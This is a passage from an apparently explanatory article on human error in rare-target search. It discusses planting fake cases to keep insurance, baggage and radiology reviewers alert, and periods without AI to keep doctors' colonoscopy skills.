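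Planting forged invoices would therefore help an insurer that already knew about forged invoices, but it might not help with the next kind of fraud. Chen and Howe describe a similar limit that Wolfe and colleagues found in luggage searches. People found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but a common water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. An insurer might do better to plant many different oddities and ask reviewers to report anything strange. Reviewers might then come to treat "strange" as a single category, though nobody appears to have tested this approach.

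Planted cases also take time. Chen and Howe compared ordinary double reading with a system in which one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted ones. The planted images increased the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In a test with realistic artificial tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and were no better overall at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. This counts against replacing a second reader with planted cases, but not against using a few to measure how much reviewers miss.

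Other attempts to change people's expectations have had mixed results. Kunar and colleagues gave people false feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. False feedback would also be hard to justify with professionals, who would stop trusting any feedback once they found out. Signing a pledge reduced the prevalence effect when people searched for letters, but not when they searched for cancer in mammograms.

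### Periods without AI

Having people regularly work without AI might preserve their skill, but no study seems to have tested this. Results from the Polish centres hint that occasional practice may not be enough. After the centres introduced AI, their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, and the detection rate in those examinations fell. A hospital could test whether regular breaks from AI help by randomly assigning some doctors to work without it for one week a month and comparing their unassisted detection rates with those of colleagues who used it all the time.
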